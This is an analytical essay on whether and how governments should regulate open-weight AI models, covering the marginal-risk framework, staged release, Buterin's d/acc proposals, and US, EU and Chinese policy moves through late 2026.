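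In July 2026 Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia came out against blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). OpenAI added its name to a letter rejecting a ban days after a group of technology companies signed it, according to CEPA, a think tank. These moves would be odd if the big laboratories wanted the law to get rid of their open competitors. The laboratories might still hope for tests that rich companies can pass more easily than poor ones, but lawmakers can partly address that by choosing whom the tests cover. For example, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would base duties on what a system can do, with the lightest duties for companies that only use other people's models.

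### Marginal risk as a standard for policy

Opponents of restriction often say that nobody has proved that open weights add much risk. The best source for this view is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 co-authors included people from Meta and Hugging Face as well as several universities. They set out six steps for anyone who claims that open models make a particular harm worse:

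1. Say who would do the harm, how, and with what resources.
2. Say how much of it already happens without open models.
3. Say what already protects people from it.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Say how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

With phone scams, for example, this would mean counting the scams that people already commit with human callers and asking whether banks' existing checks would stop the extra ones. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that these six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but don't by themselves show an increased risk.

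They then worked through two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws to be low in early 2024. But they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding flaws and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. They called the extra risk low partly because they expected defenders to cope with it, so the argument from marginal risk isn't really separate from the argument that defenders will prevail.

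Kapoor and colleagues' other example is sexual images of real people made without consent, where they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular woman and share the result with people who have no technical skill. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop, and there had already been several incidents. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop the spread of the underlying models, but they consider it feasible and right to crack down on the images and on models tailored to make them. The most careful statement of the marginal-risk test therefore recommends enforcement in a field where defence was failing.

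Casado wants marginal risk to be the test for new AI rules, but Kapoor and colleagues say their framework for assessing it is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits against the risk and ignores what people lose if a model stays closed. Both omitted factors weigh against restriction. The framework also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason for caution.

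Waiting for proof is also a problem because an unproven risk may still be large. The laboratory trial with novices didn't prove that AI helped them, but its results are consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. Waiting for proof would mean ignoring that possibility.

Waiting is reasonable for phone scams, because a government could tighten the rules as losses rose. For diseases, it makes more sense to ask the developer for evidence before release, as OpenAI tried to provide for gpt-oss. A standard that puts the burden of proof on the government when a mistake can be corrected, and on the developer when it can't, would keep most of what is sensible in Casado's proposal. Somebody would have to decide which harms belong in which group, and companies would argue about that.

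### Which parts of regulation do the texts oppose?

"Regulation" can mean a ban on releasing weights, tests before release, liability for harm, a duty to report, or controls on physical things such as chips and DNA. The texts agree about the ban but about few of the other measures.

| | Andreessen in 2023 | His firm, a16z, since 2024 | Zuckerberg in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing weights | Opposes it | Opposes it | Opposes it, but lets Meta's directors block a release |
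| Tests before release | Rejects the precautionary thinking behind them | Would accept a federal office that measures dangerous abilities | Wants the government to see unfinished models, without delaying release |
| Liability | Relies on criminal law against users | Wants it for misusing AI, not for building it | Doesn't discuss it |
| Reporting | Doesn't discuss it | Would accept a duty to publish basic facts about models | Wants laboratories to help the police find people who misuse their systems |
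| Physical controls | Ridicules the seizure of chips | Casado thinks limits on chip exports have probably done some good | Supports limits on chip exports and on harmful materials |

Beff's notes reject top-down control in general, so he would presumably dislike all five. The others would accept a fair amount of regulation, as long as it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model.

Zuckerberg's proposals are the most developed. He wants laboratories to give the government copies of models saved partway through training, along with technical staff who know how to use them. Government engineers could then look for weaknesses in critical systems and repair them before the finished model comes out. He also wants companies that build the most advanced AI to commit substantial engineering resources to this work. He prefers close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline", which he thinks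 would sometimes delay releases for no good reason.

Giving software defenders access to a model checkpoint before release would give them a head start, with little downside for the public. The head start would last from the time a useful checkpoint exists until the release, but a checkpoint early enough to allow many months of repairs might lack the abilities that matter most.

Early access would help less against disease, because there is no software to patch. Officials might learn that the next model could guide a novice through making a virus, but developing a vaccine or a better DNA screening system would still take much longer than training the model. The useful response would be to delay the release or leave the weights unpublished. Zuckerberg doesn't say whether officials could require either.

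Meta's independent directors can block a release when they review it, and Zuckerberg would like an industry-wide version of that review. This is a form of testing before release, so it would be wrong to say he opposes safeguards. But the directors work for one company. The arrangement would not stop another company from publishing a model similar to one they had blocked, and no outsider could overrule them if they approved a dangerous one.

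Liability is also weakest where defence fails. A company that expects to pay for frauds committed with its model has a good reason to prevent them. But an epidemic could cause thousands of times more damage than any developer is worth, and liability could at most bankrupt the company. Its decision-makers would not bear the full cost, so they would have too little reason to be careful.

### Between a ban and free release

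Buterin, Ethereum's founder, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, and should favour those that make defence easier than attack. He called this "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air, quicker vaccines, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

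Buterin's reason is partly political. He argues that people look for a strong ruler to protect them where attack is easy, but can live more or less as they like where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. Zuckerberg expects wide access to AI to put defenders ahead, which is the disputed claim in the case for open AI. Buterin thinks people have to build that advantage field by field, and may not get it otherwise.

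Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, is partly about what to do if powerful AI arrives before the defences do. Buterin proposes legal liability, especially for users of AI, and, if that isn't enough, a "soft pause" that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The largest AI machines would each contain a chip that needed regular permission for the machine to keep running. The permission would apply to all machines or none, so nobody could shut down only their rivals' machines.

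Buterin's proposal goes much further than any rule on open weights, even though he shares the accelerationists' dislike of concentrated power. Andreessen would see it as the "world government monitoring and controlling all computers" that a16z's 2023 essay warned against. Buterin could reply that his version covers only industrial machines, which very few people own, and not laptops. Getting rival states to agree to it is the harder problem. Still, his example makes it difficult to equate support for acceleration with opposition to all regulation.

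Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025) that AI capabilities will spread, because once the leading companies can do something, the cost of doing it falls until many others can too. She says that stopping this would take increasingly intrusive control. She calls the period between the first model with a new ability and the ability becoming widely available an adaptation buffer, and argues that society should use it to prepare.

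Toner's approach avoids much of the objection about power, since no restriction has to be permanent. A government would care only about the few frontier models with a dangerous new ability and would leave older models alone. But the approach depends on the buffer existing. If the first developer to reach a new ability publishes the weights the same day, there is no time to adapt, so her argument gives a reason to hold back that kind of release.

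The difficult case is when the buffer runs out before the defences are ready. With software, people can often do enough of the work in six or nine months to make the release tolerable, but in biology it may take years. A government would then have to either accept the risk or extend the restriction, which would gradually become the nonproliferation that Toner opposes. Her argument for preparing early is very good, but it doesn't settle which of these a government should choose.

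Companies already practise staged release, giving a few people access first and everyone else later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Casado cites GPT-2 as a false alarm, and it probably was one, but the precaution only delayed public release of the largest version until November. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the Chinese company Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

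Such an arrangement could also bind the companies that now keep their weights private. American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any laboratory using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they pass an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the proposal acknowledges that the range of models that meet both conditions may be narrow.

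This is a clever answer to the fear of capture, because the big companies would have to help their competitors in return for legal protection. It also allows for a field where defence fails, since a model that could help to make a biological weapon would presumably not pass. But the range of models that do pass could become very narrow if general ability and biological ability keep rising together.

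### What governments decided

Governments have mostly left open weights alone, and their reasons seldom depended on defenders winning. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the Biden administration's 2024 NTIA report as finding it "too difficult to conclude" whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits, which is an argument from lack of evidence. The NTIA report also recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it, which people who cite the report sometimes leave out.

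California's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety plans, accept outside audits, and be able to shut a model down. Supporters of open source feared that the shutdown requirement would stop anyone from publishing weights, and lawmakers narrowed it to copies that the developer controls. When Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he said it targeted only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection could equally support a law that also covered smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't restrict the release of weights.

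Just Security gives the backlash against SB 1047 as an example of why the Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights covered only closed models. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of published weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and in its July AI Action Plan it encouraged open models, partly because it wanted the world to build on American ones. It left the decision to release with developers, but it also called for screening of synthetic DNA, a physical control in the field where defenders are weakest.

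In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials told companies in a private meeting that the programme would not test open-weight models. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* names Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. Reporters learned of the decision from people familiar with the discussions, because the government had not published the rules.

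There are practical reasons for the programme to leave out open-weight models. It is voluntary, few Chinese companies would have sent their models to Washington, and officials can test a published model without asking anyone. But a test after release comes too late to change the copies, so the programme examines only models that a developer could still correct. The Straits Times reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach by saying that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. His argument was about delay and innovation, and he did not argue that defenders would cope.

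Six days later, Zuckerberg's essay offered the government early access to unfinished models. If Meta applied that offer to the models it publishes, it would do more than the programme asked.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues mention. Developers who publish the weights and enough information about a model don't have to prepare the technical documents required of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The strongest open models therefore face tests in Europe that the American programme doesn't require.

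### What has changed since August 2026

On the day of the White House meeting, five Democratic senators asked for permanent tests, and the November elections gave their party majorities in both houses from January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. The new version would expand incident reporting, require audits of AI that helps to build its successors, and override only weaker state laws. The roundup also describes a plan from a business leaders' group for liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

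Some of these proposals would be hard to apply to open weights. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill would also require certain developers to keep the ability to switch their systems off, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Developers cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. A duty covering every copy would therefore amount to a ban on releasing weights, while one covering only the developer's own copies, as in SB 1047, would miss the copies that are hardest to control. Lawmakers who want to allow some open releases would do better to state explicitly which models they mean.

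A licensing scheme might also have to withstand a legal challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and advises lawmakers to include free speech protections either way.

Support for open models remains strong in Congress. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

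China has changed more than the United States. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer about whether to curb foreign access to their best models, perhaps by barring public release. In October the ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then launched its new flagship model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs.

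DeepSeek, whose models were popular with the attackers who used ARTEX, followed in December. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, describes its new policy. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety. The fields are cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the company would be judging itself. The report also cites a finding that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models.

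Western opponents of restriction have long argued that if American companies hold back, Chinese companies will publish equally good weights anyway. That was a fair description of 2025. If DeepSeek and Alibaba now keep their most dangerous models private, an American company that held back could keep such a model from the public for much longer than the usual few months, and one that published would be the company making it public.
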